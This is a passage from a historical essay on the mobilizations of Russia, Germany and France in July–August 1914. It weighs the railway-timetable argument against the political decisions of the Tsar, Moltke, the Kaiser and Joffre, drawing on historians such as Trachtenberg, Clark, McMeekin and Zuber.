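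Dobrorolsky's recollections, first published in Belgrade in 1921 when he was an émigré, became the main source for the view that partial mobilization was impossible. He narrowed that claim in a fuller version of 1929, written after he had returned to the Soviet Union. He now said that the four districts could have mobilized without technical delay, but that a general mobilization ordered afterwards would have run into difficulty. He considered that risk too great because he thought war with both empires was the most likely outcome.

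Sean McMeekin, the historian who has argued most strongly for Russian responsibility, treats partial mobilization without the Warsaw railway hub as technically impossible. As Tarasov reports them, McMeekin's two books draw contradictory conclusions from this. In the first, he argues that Yanushkevich misled the government into a step that provoked Germany by not telling it that the plan was impossible. In the second, he argues that the ministers knew, and that partial mobilization was a diplomatic trick to convince France and above all Britain that Russia had given Germany no pretext.

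Dobrorolsky's later account is easier to believe. Russia had mobilized part of its army against Japan in 1904, and in November 1912 it had telegrams ready for another partial mobilization, which the Tsar cancelled. Officers do not usually draft orders they know to be impossible. The staff's fear was still reasonable, but it depended on a political forecast. A partial mobilization was dangerous if Germany was going to fight, but clumsy and tolerable if Germany was going to stand aside. Railway officers could predict how a second order would affect the trains, but they had no special knowledge of whether Russia would need one.

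### 29 July: an order approved and withdrawn

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. That day and the next, Russia told Germany and Austria-Hungary that it was mobilizing in the four districts. Meanwhile, Yanushkevich had two decrees prepared, one for partial mobilization and one for general, and the Tsar signed both so that the government could choose quickly.

On the afternoon of 29 July the German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès, gave Sazonov a warning from Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize. Sazonov took this as proof that Germany supported Austria-Hungary and that a partial mobilization would not keep Germany neutral. He and the military chiefs decided on general mobilization, and the Tsar agreed by telephone.

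Dobrorolsky had to collect the signatures of the war, navy and interior ministers before he could send the mobilization order. The historian Dominic Lieven has used Dobrorolsky's description of these visits to show how hard the decision was. Nikolai Maklakov, the interior minister, was praying in his study. Ivan Grigorovich, the navy minister, could not believe what he was reading and said that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. Once he had all three signatures, Dobrorolsky took the order to the central telegraph office, where the clerks cleared the lines.

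Then Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him, because the Tsar had changed his mind after receiving a conciliatory telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm. The telegraph office sent out the partial mobilization order instead at about midnight. Basily had called on Paléologue at eleven to tell him that general mobilization was beginning in secret, but this news was almost immediately out of date.

The withdrawal matters to the argument about timetables because the Tsar overruled both his generals and his foreign minister at the last possible moment, and railway schedules did not prevent him from doing so. However, the order had not yet gone out, and no reservist had left home.

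### 30 July: the general order

The Tsar's second thoughts lasted less than a day. On the morning of 30 July the war minister and the chief of staff telephoned him to try to change his mind, but he refused to discuss it, so they turned to Sazonov. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that without prompt mobilization against Germany, Russia might lose the war before it had drawn its sword. Krivoshein spoke of "a certain catastrophe".

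Sazonov published an account of the day in a French review in the 1920s. According to a newspaper summary of it, *Tsar and the War*, Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov that only the immediate mobilization of all the empire's forces could save the country. Sazonov telephoned the palace at Peterhof and spoke to Tsar Nicholas, who received him that afternoon, resisted for about an hour and gave in.

Yanushkevich had said he would smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again. The telegrams went out at 6 p.m.

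### What the Russian leaders expected Germany to do

Russia's leaders had been warned that mobilizing could bring war with Germany. On 25 July the British ambassador, George Buchanan, told Sazonov that if Russia mobilized, Germany would not be content to mobilize in turn and would probably declare war at once. From 26 July, Pourtalès had instructions to say that Russian preparations would lead Germany to mobilize. Sazonov had one reason to think a partial mobilization was safe, because the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told foreign ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not respond if Russia mobilized only in the south. Germany withdrew that assurance with its warning of 29 July.

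Sazonov also overestimated how well Germany and Russia could hide a mobilization. He wrote in his memoirs that Germany could call up reservists quietly by personal notices and complete much of its mobilization before anyone noticed. Van Evera connects this belief with the shock of 1912, when Russian intelligence failed to detect Austrian preparations in Galicia. Sazonov also hoped that Russia's own general mobilization could be secret. His ministry's record for 31 July describes a wish to proceed "as far as possible secretly", to avoid worsening relations with Germany. Together, the two beliefs gave him a motive to mobilize first, since Germany might already have started and Russia might gain some days unobserved.

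According to a story that the Italian historian Luigi Albertini got secondhand, officials at the Russian foreign ministry were stupefied when Pourtalès walked in on the morning of 31 July holding one of the red mobilization posters from the street. Albertini thought Sazonov's ignorance of the posters explained a great deal. But the ministry's own words, "as far as possible", suggest that somebody there knew secrecy had limits.

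Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, supported a tough line in meetings, and in June 1914 he had been behind a newspaper article that proclaimed Russia ready for war. But during the crisis he used informal channels to make sure Sazonov knew how weak the army was. Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, infers that Sukhomlinov felt unable to say this in front of his fellow ministers. If so, the cabinet decided on 24 July without a frank military opinion. Yanushkevich was clearer by 30 July, when he argued from the assumption that war with Germany was coming and that Russia would fight it badly if it mobilized late.

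The Tsar seems to have believed to the last that he could mobilize and still negotiate. On 31 July he telegraphed Wilhelm that it was technically impossible to stop the preparations, and promised that his troops would make no provocative move while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. Sazonov had likewise told Pourtalès that a mobilized Russian army could wait behind its frontier for weeks. He was right about the army, but he did not account for how a German government would respond to it, which Boisdeffre had explained to the Tsar's father in 1892.

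Dobrorolsky claimed to have foreseen everything. In a passage that nearly every history of the crisis quotes, he wrote that after the decisions of 24 and 25 July the war was already a decided thing, and the telegrams between the governments were mere staging for a historical drama. Trachtenberg finds this "perhaps too extreme". Tarasov objects more basically that English-speaking historians have quoted a translation of a translation. Dobrorolsky's Russian phrase means that war was already "predetermined". It is impersonal and fatalistic, and in context it could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. The French translator wrote *chose décidée* and the German *beschlossene Sache*, both of which suggest that somebody had made a decision. McMeekin's "already a settled matter" and the "decided thing" of Christopher Clark, author of *The Sleepwalkers*, come from these translations.

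Even correctly translated, the sentence comes from a man who wanted to appear wiser than his superiors. Dobrorolsky himself complained that the press of three countries had used his memoir for polemics. Frantz, an archivist at the Reichsarchiv, the German national archive, was among the first Germans to discuss it, in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. He welcomed the testimony and doubted that the documents would ever give scholars an objective picture of those last days in St Petersburg. The memoir is valuable for what Dobrorolsky did himself, such as carrying the order from one ministry to the next, but it is only one opinion among several on what the government had privately decided.

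### What was secret and what Berlin detected

Russia concealed its first and last steps and announced the one in the middle. The times below come from Van Evera.

| Measure | Order | Russian policy | When Berlin knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period Preparatory to War | 4 p.m. on 25 July to 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | Secret | First reports early on 26 July, firm conclusion at 4 p.m. on 27 July |
| Partial mobilization | 29 July | Announced to Germany and Austria-Hungary | From the announcement |
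| General mobilization | 6 p.m. on 30 July | Secret at first | Rumours late on 30 July, reliable confirmation at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

Secrecy therefore gained Russia up to two days at the start and less than one day at the end. The enemy will soon learn of an order that calls up millions of reservists, because the reservists themselves have to be told.

Russia's attempt to hide its preparations had harmful consequences. On 29 July Sazonov "solemnly assured" Pourtalès that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, but the German general staff had known for two days about preparations in the districts opposite East Prussia. The French government did not help when it advised Russia on 30 July to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. Early that morning the Tsar had telegraphed Wilhelm that the measures then in force had been decided five days earlier because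 of Austria's preparations. He probably meant to reassure Wilhelm, who instead concluded that Russia had a head start of nearly a week.

### Provocation or precaution

Clark judges that the decisions of 24 and 25 July were "highly likely (if not certain) to further escalate the crisis", but he does not think they made war unavoidable. He thinks they narrowed the remaining choices while France and Russia tried to keep the peace by a show of force. Trachtenberg agrees about the risk and adds that the secrecy proves the Russians knew of it, since they could have taken harmless steps openly. The inference is fair but weaker than it looks, because armies routinely hide readiness measures, and France tried to hide its own that same week.

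McMeekin goes much further and argues that Russia wanted a European war to take Constantinople and the Straits from the Ottoman Empire. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books credits him with showing how large Russian ambitions were, but sides with his critics. They say he passes over evidence that Russia meant to get its way by threats. They also point out that the Russian army paid rather little attention to the Near East when the war came. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the events of 29 July, when the tsar recalled the mobilization order from the telegraph office because of a friendly telegram, which a ruler bent on war would not have done.

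Russia's slowness to mobilize counts against all three. Krivopalov puts the average journey of a Russian reservist at 1,000 kilometres, compared with 300 for a German. A Russian army that began to mobilize on the same day as the German would finish later, so the staff wanted to do as much as it could beforehand. Krivopalov thinks these preparations looked like hidden mobilization to the Germans but were not. Lieven holds that Europe's fate still depended on the diplomats for several days after the preparatory period began. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in Jervis and colleagues, considers the dispute over who moved first a distraction, because he believes that Germany wanted a continental war and that Russia and France mobilized only when they saw one coming within days.

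Russia's slow mobilization was a good reason to start early, but it explains less well why the army prepared in Warsaw and Vilna on 26 July, when Austria-Hungary was mobilizing against Serbia and Germany had not mobilized at all. Russia would be weakest in those districts if Germany entered the war, so the staff could hardly leave them out, and it distrusted a partial mobilization for the same reason. The German staff was counting on that weakness. It planned to leave only a thin screen of troops in the east while it fought France, so each day the Russians saved in Warsaw and Vilna shortened the time Germany had to win in the west.

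## Germany: a mobilization plan that included an attack

Germany ordered general mobilization on 1 August, two days after Russia, and its troops entered Belgium on 4 August. No other great power moved so fast from mobilizing to invading. Russia, Austria-Hungary and France planned to assemble their armies behind their own frontiers, where their governments could, at least in principle, hold them during negotiations. Germany's plan required troops to enter neutral Luxembourg and Belgium before most of the army had boarded its trains.

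The Tsar had hoped to keep negotiating while Russia mobilized. Some German leaders may not have known how little time Germany's plan left for negotiation.

### Why the army had to attack at once

The order that Kaiser Wilhelm and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg signed on 1 August told the army and navy to make ready for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans", according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*. Those plans included an attack, though the order did not mention it.

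The General Staff issued new deployment orders every April and usually destroyed the old ones. Between the wars, archivists summarized the orders that survived, and *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) prints their summaries. In the orders for 1914–15, the staff assigned 23 of the 26 army corps and 11 of the 13 reserve corps to the west. Three army corps and one reserve corps formed the core of the Eighth Army in the east, and the last reserve corps guarded the northern coast.

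Moltke and his staff reached this plan by the following reasoning:

1. Germany was not strong enough to beat France and Russia at the same time. Moltke wrote in December 1911 that Russia could withdraw into its vast interior after a lost battle, while France lacked the reserves of men for a long war. The army therefore had to defeat France first.
2. It had to do so before Russia was ready, and Moltke allowed about six weeks.
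3. France had fortified its border with Germany. Moltke estimated that an attack from German territory would take three months and give Russia too great a head start, so the army had to go round the fortresses, through Belgium and Luxembourg.
4. The two northernmost armies, about 600,000 men, had to pass through a gap a few kilometres wide between Aachen and the Dutch border. Liège, a ring of twelve forts around a railway junction, blocked the far side.
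5. Belgium would strengthen Liège as it mobilized. The Germans therefore had to take it within days, using brigades that could march before their reservists had arrived.

Van Evera classes the last step as an unusual kind of preemption, an attack made to forestall the other side's preparations for defence. Belgium had no plans to attack Germany, but the German plan depended on reaching Liège before Belgium mobilized.

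The table sets the plan beside the events. The dates for the raids on Liège come from the orders for 1913–14.

| Mobilization day | Date | Plan | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 August | Troops enter Luxembourg | German troops occupy Luxembourg; Germany demands passage through Belgium |
| 2nd | 3 August | Belgium must answer by 6 p.m. | Belgium refuses; Germany declares war on France |
| 3rd | 4 August | | German troops invade Belgium |
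| Night of 4th to 5th | 5–6 August | Five brigades raid Liège | The raid begins, and the forts hold out |
| 5th, evening | 6 August | Main concentration by rail begins | It begins on time |
| About the 10th | 11 August | Second raid, by three divisions, if the first fails | The Germans hold the city but not all the forts |
| 12th | 13 August | Last day for opening the roads through Liège | Some forts are still resisting |
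| 15th | 16 August | | The last forts fall |

Germany invaded Belgium two days before its main concentration began. The staff chose the date to suit the attack on Liège, not the railway movement that followed. paulham gives the planners' total for that movement as 20,800 trains, carrying 2,070,000 men and 400,000 tonnes of material. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, the traffic of the fifth to fourteenth days needed 165,000 closed wagons and 60,000 open ones, and 563 trains a day crossed the Rhine over fifteen bridges.

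### How Liège entered the plan

Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor as chief of the General Staff, had intended to march around Liège through the southern tip of the Netherlands. Moltke dropped this plan because he feared a British blockade and wanted a neutral Netherlands to serve as a "windpipe" through which Germany could still trade in a long war. German troops therefore had to pass through the narrow gap at Aachen and storm the fortress at Liège.

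Gerhard Gross, in his chapter in the volume edited by Ehlert and colleagues, dates the raid to the orders for 1909–10. He and Annika Mombauer agree that it left the government almost no time for a settlement once mobilization began. Moltke had wanted to insure Germany against a long war, but his plan made war harder to avoid.

The staff had other ways past Liège. If the roads were still blocked on the twelfth day, the Second Army was to besiege the fortress and pass south of it, and the First Army could cross Dutch territory if the high command explicitly ordered it. Moltke preferred the raid because he expected it to keep the Dutch out of the war and the right wing on schedule.

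Bethmann knew part of this. In December 1912 Moltke wrote to him that an offensive against France would make it "necessary to violate Belgian neutrality", and Gross adds that Moltke kept the government informed of his operational plans. The raid, however, was a closely guarded secret. An officer was to carry the order by hand to the general in Hanover who would lead it, and the staff was to settle the demands on Belgium orally with the chancellor and the Foreign Office. In the usual account, Bethmann learned of the raid only on 31 July. This is compatible with Gross's statement, since Bethmann could have known that the army would cross Belgium without knowing that it had to start on the third day. If the usual account is right, he spent the last week of July negotiating without knowing how soon a mobilization order would end the talks.

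### From two deployments to one

The General Staff kept a second plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, up to date until Moltke dropped it in April 1913. It would have sent the main army against Russia while France stayed out of the war, at least at first.

Moltke no longer believed that France would stand aside. When the retired Schlieffen argued in a December 1912 memorandum that Russia would hesitate to invade, Moltke wrote in the margin that Russia and France would mobilize simultaneously and both be Germany's enemies. Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, explained in September 1914 that a single deployment also avoided "half measures".

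The historian Adolf Gasser took the decision as proof that Moltke had resolved to attack both countries by 1915 at the latest. Ulrich Trumpener, in *War Premeditated?* (1976), a study of German intelligence in July 1914, objects that Gasser's evidence is entirely circumstantial. Moltke's reasoning about the Franco-Russian alliance is enough to explain the change. His forecast was reasonable, but by acting on it he left Germany with no way to respond if it proved wrong.

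The orders for 1914–15 allowed the Eighth Army to go west if Russia stayed neutral, and the staff had prepared the trains for this, but it had nothing ready in case France stayed neutral. If Russia or Britain declared war alone, the orders required German diplomats to "force France to make a final decision". The government also could not call up part of the army as a warning, as Russia did on 29 July, because the corps depended on one another's preparations and the staff considered partial mobilization impossible.

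### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Most histories call the German war plan the Schlieffen Plan, after a memorandum that Schlieffen wrote in the winter of 1905–06. It described a huge right wing sweeping through the Low Countries and, if necessary, round the west of Paris. Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army major, argues in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* that this was never a war plan. He believes that German generals invented the plan after 1918 to explain their defeat at the Battle of the Marne, which stopped the German advance near Paris in September 1914. They could then say that Schlieffen had left a plan that was sure to win and that Moltke had ruined it.

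Zuber gives several reasons for this. Schlieffen's family kept the memorandum among his private papers. It used divisions the army did not have, so Zuber reads it as an argument for a bigger army. In the exercises Schlieffen set his officers, the German side fought in Lorraine and Belgium and never marched round Paris. Zuber concludes that Schlieffen and Moltke meant to meet a French attack near the border and counterattack. He also treats the raid on Liège as a response to the situation of 1911–12, when the Germans had to expect Britain to fight and Belgium to side with Britain.

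Robert Foley, also writing in Ehlert and colleagues, answers that the exercises were mainly for training. The staff sent its reports on them to every corps and classed the reports only as secret, yet Moltke ordered officers to destroy old copies of a mere staff handbook when the French tried to obtain it. If the exercises had revealed the war plan, the staff would have guarded the reports more closely. Foley also points to the deployment orders for 1905–06, which already had the army advancing through Belgium and the Netherlands. Mombauer cites the papers of Gerhard Tappen, a staff officer, to show that the plan for the raid on Liège existed by 1910, before the events that Zuber says produced it.

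Gross concedes that Zuber has shown German planning to be more flexible than historians had thought. But in *There Never Was a 'Schlieffen Plan'* (2010), Zuber called Gross's account of the new documents cursory and inaccurate, and claimed that the documents proved his own case. Zuber's critics also disagreed with one another. Terence Holmes, who had argued against Zuber for years, did not find the work of Foley, Gross or Mombauer helpful, according to Connecticut in World War 1's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*.

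On the plan of 1914, the critics have the stronger case. Under the orders for 1914–15, the main body "will advance through Belgium and Luxembourg into France", whatever the French do first. These orders survive only in archivists' summaries, but the archivists had no reason to invent an invasion of Belgium. German archivists in the 1930s were trying to defend Germany on the question of war guilt, and in 1934 their director refused to publish a Schlieffen memorandum because it would damage that defence. Mombauer prefers to call the plan the Moltke Plan, since Moltke had been changing it for eight years, and she thinks the debate has little bearing on the origins of the war. She is right about July 1914, because what mattered then was the orders in force.

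### What German intelligence reported

Because Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, every report from Russia was important. The army's intelligence service, under Major Walter Nicolai, alerted its officers in the border districts on 25 July, the day the Russian preparatory measures began. It sent agents it called "tension travellers" to look for signs of mobilization. One of them, Henoumont, made two round trips to Warsaw within days. Another agent in Russia, Stratton, was an executive of a London company.

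Trumpener reconstructs this work largely from a secret history by Fritz Gempp, the intelligence officer at Königsberg in 1914. On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess incoming reports, and from 27 to 30 July the board wrote a daily summary, normally at about 4 p.m. In the first, it made the serious mistake of reporting that Russia had already ordered mobilization in the Kiev and Odessa districts, which Russia did only two days later. The error came mainly from the German military attaché in St Petersburg, but his French counterpart had told Paris the same thing.

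Germany did not respond to this supposed mobilization with its own. That same day, Foreign Secretary Jagow gave his assurance about a Russian mobilization in the south. He may not have seen the summary, but Moltke's staff wrote it, and Moltke did not ask for mobilization either. On 27 July, the fear of losing a few days was not yet strong enough to make Germany mobilize.

The reports of the next three days were worse. By the morning of 30 July Henoumont had seen "numerous troop transports" moving from Kiev towards the Austrian border, and an agent in Ukraine reported that a division had left Poltava for Kiev. That day's summary listed martial law in Kovno, Grodno and Vilna, all opposite East Prussia. General Hermann von François, who commanded the corps nearest the border, sent his wife a coded telegram that morning saying the "music" was about to start. Berlin was more cautious, and at first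 somewhat sceptical of reports of a Russian general mobilization.

Trumpener's title refers to a claim that the German army had been preparing for war since early July. Fritz Fischer, the German historian best known for blaming Germany for the war, suggests that the staff had finished its preparations by 18 July. Nicolai's alert of 25 July is evidence against this, since a staff that expected war within weeks would have had good reason to send its agents to Russia sooner. The alert is not conclusive, because the mobilization plan was complete every year anyway and needed little extra work.

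### Moltke's memorandum and Bethmann's reversal

On 28 July Moltke wrote an assessment of the political situation for Bethmann, in which he described a chain of mobilizations. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, Russia would mobilize against Austria-Hungary, which would then have to call up the rest of its army. That would make a clash with Russia unavoidable and oblige Germany to mobilize in support of its ally. France would follow Russia. Moltke expected the resulting war to ruin European civilization for decades.

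Moltke did not ask for mobilization, but he asked Bethmann to find out quickly whether Russia and France were prepared to fight, because both were making preparations short of mobilization that would let them finish mobilizing sooner once they gave the order. He thought Germany's military position was worsening daily. This fear of a rival's head start did not depend on his wanting a war. Bethmann's warning to Sazonov on 29 July was also meant to address that fear, but it backfired.

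Until that evening Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary and passed on British proposals without pressing them. Then a report arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had warned him that Britain might not stand aside if France were drawn into the war. Just before 3 a.m. on 30 July Bethmann began sending urgent telegrams to his ambassador in Vienna. He asked Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, with its army halted in Belgrade, and to resume talks with Russia. He wrote that Germany would honour the alliance but would not let Austria-Hungary drag it into a world war while ignoring German advice.

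Vienna gave no clear answer that day. Meanwhile Moltke was urging Conrad to mobilize against Russia at once. When Berchtold saw the two sets of advice together on 31 July, he asked who was in charge in Berlin. By then Bethmann had weakened his own position by sending Vienna another appeal on the evening of 30 July and then suspending it. In an unsent draft explaining the suspension, he wrote that the General Staff had told him the neighbours' preparations, especially in the east, required a quick decision.

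Historians disagree about how sincere the appeals were. Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, regrets that the Germans waited so long to show interest in a settlement, but he thinks this is how governments bargain, because only the danger of war makes them compromise. If Copeland is right that Germany preferred a continental war, the appeals were mostly for show. Their timing supports Trachtenberg, at least in Bethmann's case, because he changed course within hours of learning that Britain might fight. He gave way again when his generals told him time was short.

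### 31 July: danger of war and two ultimatums

On the evening of 30 July, Moltke and Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, pressed Bethmann to proclaim a state of "imminent danger of war", and he agreed to decide by noon the next day. The three were meeting shortly before noon when Pourtalès's telegram arrived, confirming Russia's general mobilization. According to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, they immediately agreed to ask the Kaiser for the proclamation. Germany would probably have taken this step within a day or so even without the telegram, but the news made the decision easy and let Bethmann present it to the German public as a response to Russia.

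The proclamation was Germany's counterpart to the Russian preparatory period. It imposed martial law, closed the frontier and put troops on guard along the border and the railways. Unlike the Russians, the Germans expected to order mobilization within about two days.

That afternoon the government sent its ultimatums. Russia had twelve hours to stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. France had eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. If France promised neutrality, the German ambassador was to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a pledge until the war ended, a demand no French government could have accepted. Germany needed an answer from France because its only deployment plan was aimed at France, and it could not fight Russia while France remained undecided behind it. Moltke wrote on 1 August that he had never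 put much faith in French neutrality, and that if France's attitude was in doubt Germany would have to declare war on it immediately.

Herwig counts Bethmann, Falkenhayn and Moltke as the inner circle that made the decision with the Kaiser. He finds plenty of doubt and incompetence among them but rejects the idea that they slid into war, because they decided after a full discussion and believed that Germany's position would worsen with time.

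### 1 August: the Kaiser turns east

The Kaiser signed the mobilization order at about 5 p.m. on 1 August, and Moltke left the palace with it. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from Lichnowsky, who believed Grey had offered to keep Britain neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser had Moltke called back and told him they could now simply march the whole army east.

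Moltke refused. He told the Kaiser that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that the arrangements had taken a year of hard work and could not be altered once settled. Barbara Tuchman's popular history of August 1914, excerpted in Chicago Boyz (2018), describes him picturing 11,000 trains tangled in confusion and soldiers separated from their supplies. The Kaiser answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." The uncle, also named Helmuth von Moltke, had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870.

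According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, Moltke also warned that turning east would let the French attack the Germans "in the rear". France had ordered its own mobilization that afternoon, and Germany's only evidence of what the French army would do was a telegram. Better railways would not have resolved this objection, because it depended on whether Germany could trust Britain and France.

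The Kaiser and Moltke reached a compromise under which the army would concentrate in the west as planned but not attack, and large forces could go east afterwards. The Kaiser telegraphed King George V of Britain that for technical reasons he could no longer change the mobilization, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. He added that his troops were being ordered by telegraph and telephone not to cross the frontier. Over Moltke's protests, he also stopped the 16th Division at Trier, which was due to occupy Luxembourg and its railways. Moltke returned to his headquarters in despair and refused to sign the order halting the division.

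Late that night the King replied that there must have been a misunderstanding. Grey had made no such offer. The Kaiser showed Moltke the telegram and told him, "Now you can do what you want." German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

Railway officers later took offence at Moltke's answer. In 1925 General Hermann von Staabs published a book to show that the railways could have done what the Kaiser asked, or most of it. According to HistoryNet, he calculated that they could have moved a million men in four armies to the east in ten days. But Staabs was defending his old department, and he had eleven years to work out a timetable that Moltke would have needed overnight. Popular accounts call him the railway chief of 1914, but Wilhelm Groener had taken over by then.

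A rough calculation suggests that his figure was possible. A million men is about 22 corps. At 140 trains per corps, they would have needed about 3,100 trains, or 310 a day for ten days. *the railways of august 1914* (2014), a blog post that also draws on Tuchman, adds an equal number of trains for each corps's supplies. At 50 trains a day on a double line, the army would have needed six or seven such lines for the troops alone and about twelve with the supplies. The western deployment used thirteen. Germany had lines running across the country because, as *Railroads During Mobilization-4* explains, Schlieffen's strategy relied on moving forces rapidly to the east after a victory over France. It is less certain that enough stations near the Russian border could have unloaded so many trains.

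The staff still had an eastern deployment on paper in 1913–14, but only as a study, and it had prepared no eastern deployment of the main army for 1914–15. The same blog post is therefore half right when it mentions existing plans for swinging the army east. An old study might have shortened the planning, but each corps would still have needed new departure times, wagons and food along the route.

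Moltke had some days to spare, because when the Kaiser spoke to him, the first day of mobilization had not begun and the main concentration was five days away. He was in a better position than Conrad had been the day before, because hardly any of his trains had left.

### Physical limits and planned ones

Some of Germany's constraints in 1914 were physical. The railways could carry only so many trains, so the army needed until about 17 August to reach the western frontier with all its supplies. It could not have broken through the French fortresses quickly. By 1 August, Germany could not have sent the whole army east on schedule, because nobody could write that many new timetables overnight.

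The staff's own decisions created other constraints. In 1913 it stopped preparing an eastern deployment, although it had kept such a plan up to date for years and could have continued. It aimed the only remaining plan at France, so a quarrel with Russia required an ultimatum to Paris. It chose a route that avoided the Netherlands and therefore led through Liège, which it planned to storm by surprise. The staff had a military reason for each choice, but railway capacity did not require any of them.

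The most important of these choices was to make invasion part of mobilization. On the evening of 1 August, the Kaiser separated the two for several hours by telegraph and telephone. He could not easily send the army to Russia, but he could mobilize it, let it assemble in the west and forbid it to cross the border. He would have lost the surprise at Liège and some of the days the plan allowed for beating France.

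It is hard to say how long Moltke could have waited. The raid of 5–6 August failed to take the Liège forts, and the last of them fell to heavy siege guns on the 16th. The German armies were still assembling then, so the failure delayed the general advance by a few days at most. If Germany had waited until 8 or 9 August to enter Belgium, its troops would have faced a better-prepared garrison, and the advance into France might have started a week late, a delay that Moltke thought could lose the war.

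## France and Britain: the cost of each day's delay

General Joseph Joffre, head of the French General Staff since 1911, shared Moltke's fear of starting late. He told his government that every day it waited would lose France a strip of territory. The cabinet nevertheless refused him a mobilization order on 30 July and again on 31 July, and it held its troops back from the frontier. The British cabinet waited until 4 August to mobilize its army, although the army's timetable was based on Britain and France starting together.

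### What Plan XVII needed

Plan XVII, which France's Superior War Council approved in 1913, set out in detail how the army would mobilize and concentrate but was much vaguer about what it would do next. According to Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914 l'offensive à outrance mythe ou réalité*, Joffre told his army commanders in a secret directive that he would attack the German armies with all his forces united, with one attack between the Vosges and the Moselle and the other north of a line from Verdun to Metz. Three of the five future commanders tried to have the directive amended. When one of them, General Ruffey, objected that events would not go that way, Joffre answered that this was how he conceived it.

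Joffre wanted to attack before Germany had finished mobilizing its reserves and at the same time as the Russians, so he could not start late. His staff had prepared ten railway lines across the country, each able to carry two army corps. A French corps filled 117 trains, so a line carrying two corps had to run 234 trains between the fourth and tenth days of mobilization, or about 33 a day. The reserve divisions had to be in place by the thirteenth day.

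Until then, a covering force from five army corps, stationed near the border between Mézières and Belfort, had to protect the concentration. France kept the corps' leading units almost at war strength in peacetime. In 1913 it had also lengthened military service from two years to three, partly because it feared a sudden German attack, which raised its peacetime army from 520,000 to 736,000 men. The first covering units could be ready within three to eight hours of the order, and the rest between the second and fourth days. They were to stop German patrols and then delay any larger force that threatened the stations where the main army would leave its trains. Many of those stations, such as those around Nancy, Toul and Épinal, were close to the border. If the Germans reached them first, the French would have to unload further back.

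### Joffre's warning

At 7 a.m. on 30 July Joffre asked the war minister, Adolphe Messimy, for a mobilization order, or at least an order to cover the frontier. He warned that the enemy might otherwise enter France without firing a shot. He asked again on 31 July, after Germany had proclaimed a danger of war. According to his memoirs, as quoted by Van Evera, he warned that France would lose "ten to twelve miles for each day of delay" in calling up reservists (16 to 19 kilometres), which would mean "the initial abandonment of much of our territory". Van Evera dates this warning to 29 July, but 31 July fits better, because Joffre counted the loss "from this evening onwards" and asked for the covering order in the same message.

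The figure is close to the distance an army marched in a day. *Military Operations*, the British official history (Edmonds, 1933), counts forty miles as three marches. Joffre seems to have reasoned that if the Germans started a day earlier, they would be a day's march further into France before he could meet them.

This was sound only if Germany had a head start, and Joffre believed it did. On 28 July he received a delayed dispatch from the French ambassador in Berlin about German preliminary measures. He concluded that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least seven days and might be almost fully mobilized. He also had a German planning document that described "quiet measures" of this kind. But the German lead he was asking the cabinet to make up for mostly did not exist. German intelligence had alerted its border officers only on 25 July, and the army had no mobilization order until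 1 August.

Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was calmer about short delays. He seemed to think that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Joffre had no such margin, because the French and German armies needed about the same time to assemble.

On 31 July the cabinet gave Joffre part of what he wanted. The covering order went out at 5.40 p.m., to take effect at 9 p.m., but the government still withheld general mobilization. By 1 August, according to President Poincaré, Joffre was warning of an "irreparable state of inferiority", and that afternoon the ministers agreed to general mobilization. The historian Stephen Schuker, in Jervis and colleagues, argues that soldiers had little political power in France and Russia compared with Germany. His argument fits France better than Russia, where the generals got general mobilization within a day of the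 Tsar's refusal, though even in Paris Joffre had to wait only a little over two days.

### The ten-kilometre line

On 30 July the French government forbade any soldier or patrol to cross a line from Hussigny, on the Luxembourg border, to Delle, on the Swiss one. The order named the places along the line, which ran on average ten kilometres inside France. Edmonds says the order was meant to avoid frontier incidents. If a nervous patrol opened fire, each side could blame the other, and France needed help from a British government that had not yet decided whether to fight.

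At Joffre's rate, ten kilometres equalled the ground lost through a little more than half a day's delay. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the covering troops could march back into the strip in a few hours once the government let them.

Germany also wanted to appear the injured party. According to Edmonds, its General Staff drafted the demand for passage through Belgium as early as 26 July, before France had begun to mobilize. In it, Germany claimed to have definite intelligence that French forces intended to march on the Meuse by way of Givet and Namur. When Germany declared war on France on 3 August, it alleged that French patrols had crossed the frontier and French aircraft had violated German territory. The ten-kilometre order made the charge about patrols hard to believe. German troops had entered France at four points on 2 August, so Poincaré could tell parliament on 4 August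 that Germany had violated French soil before declaring war.

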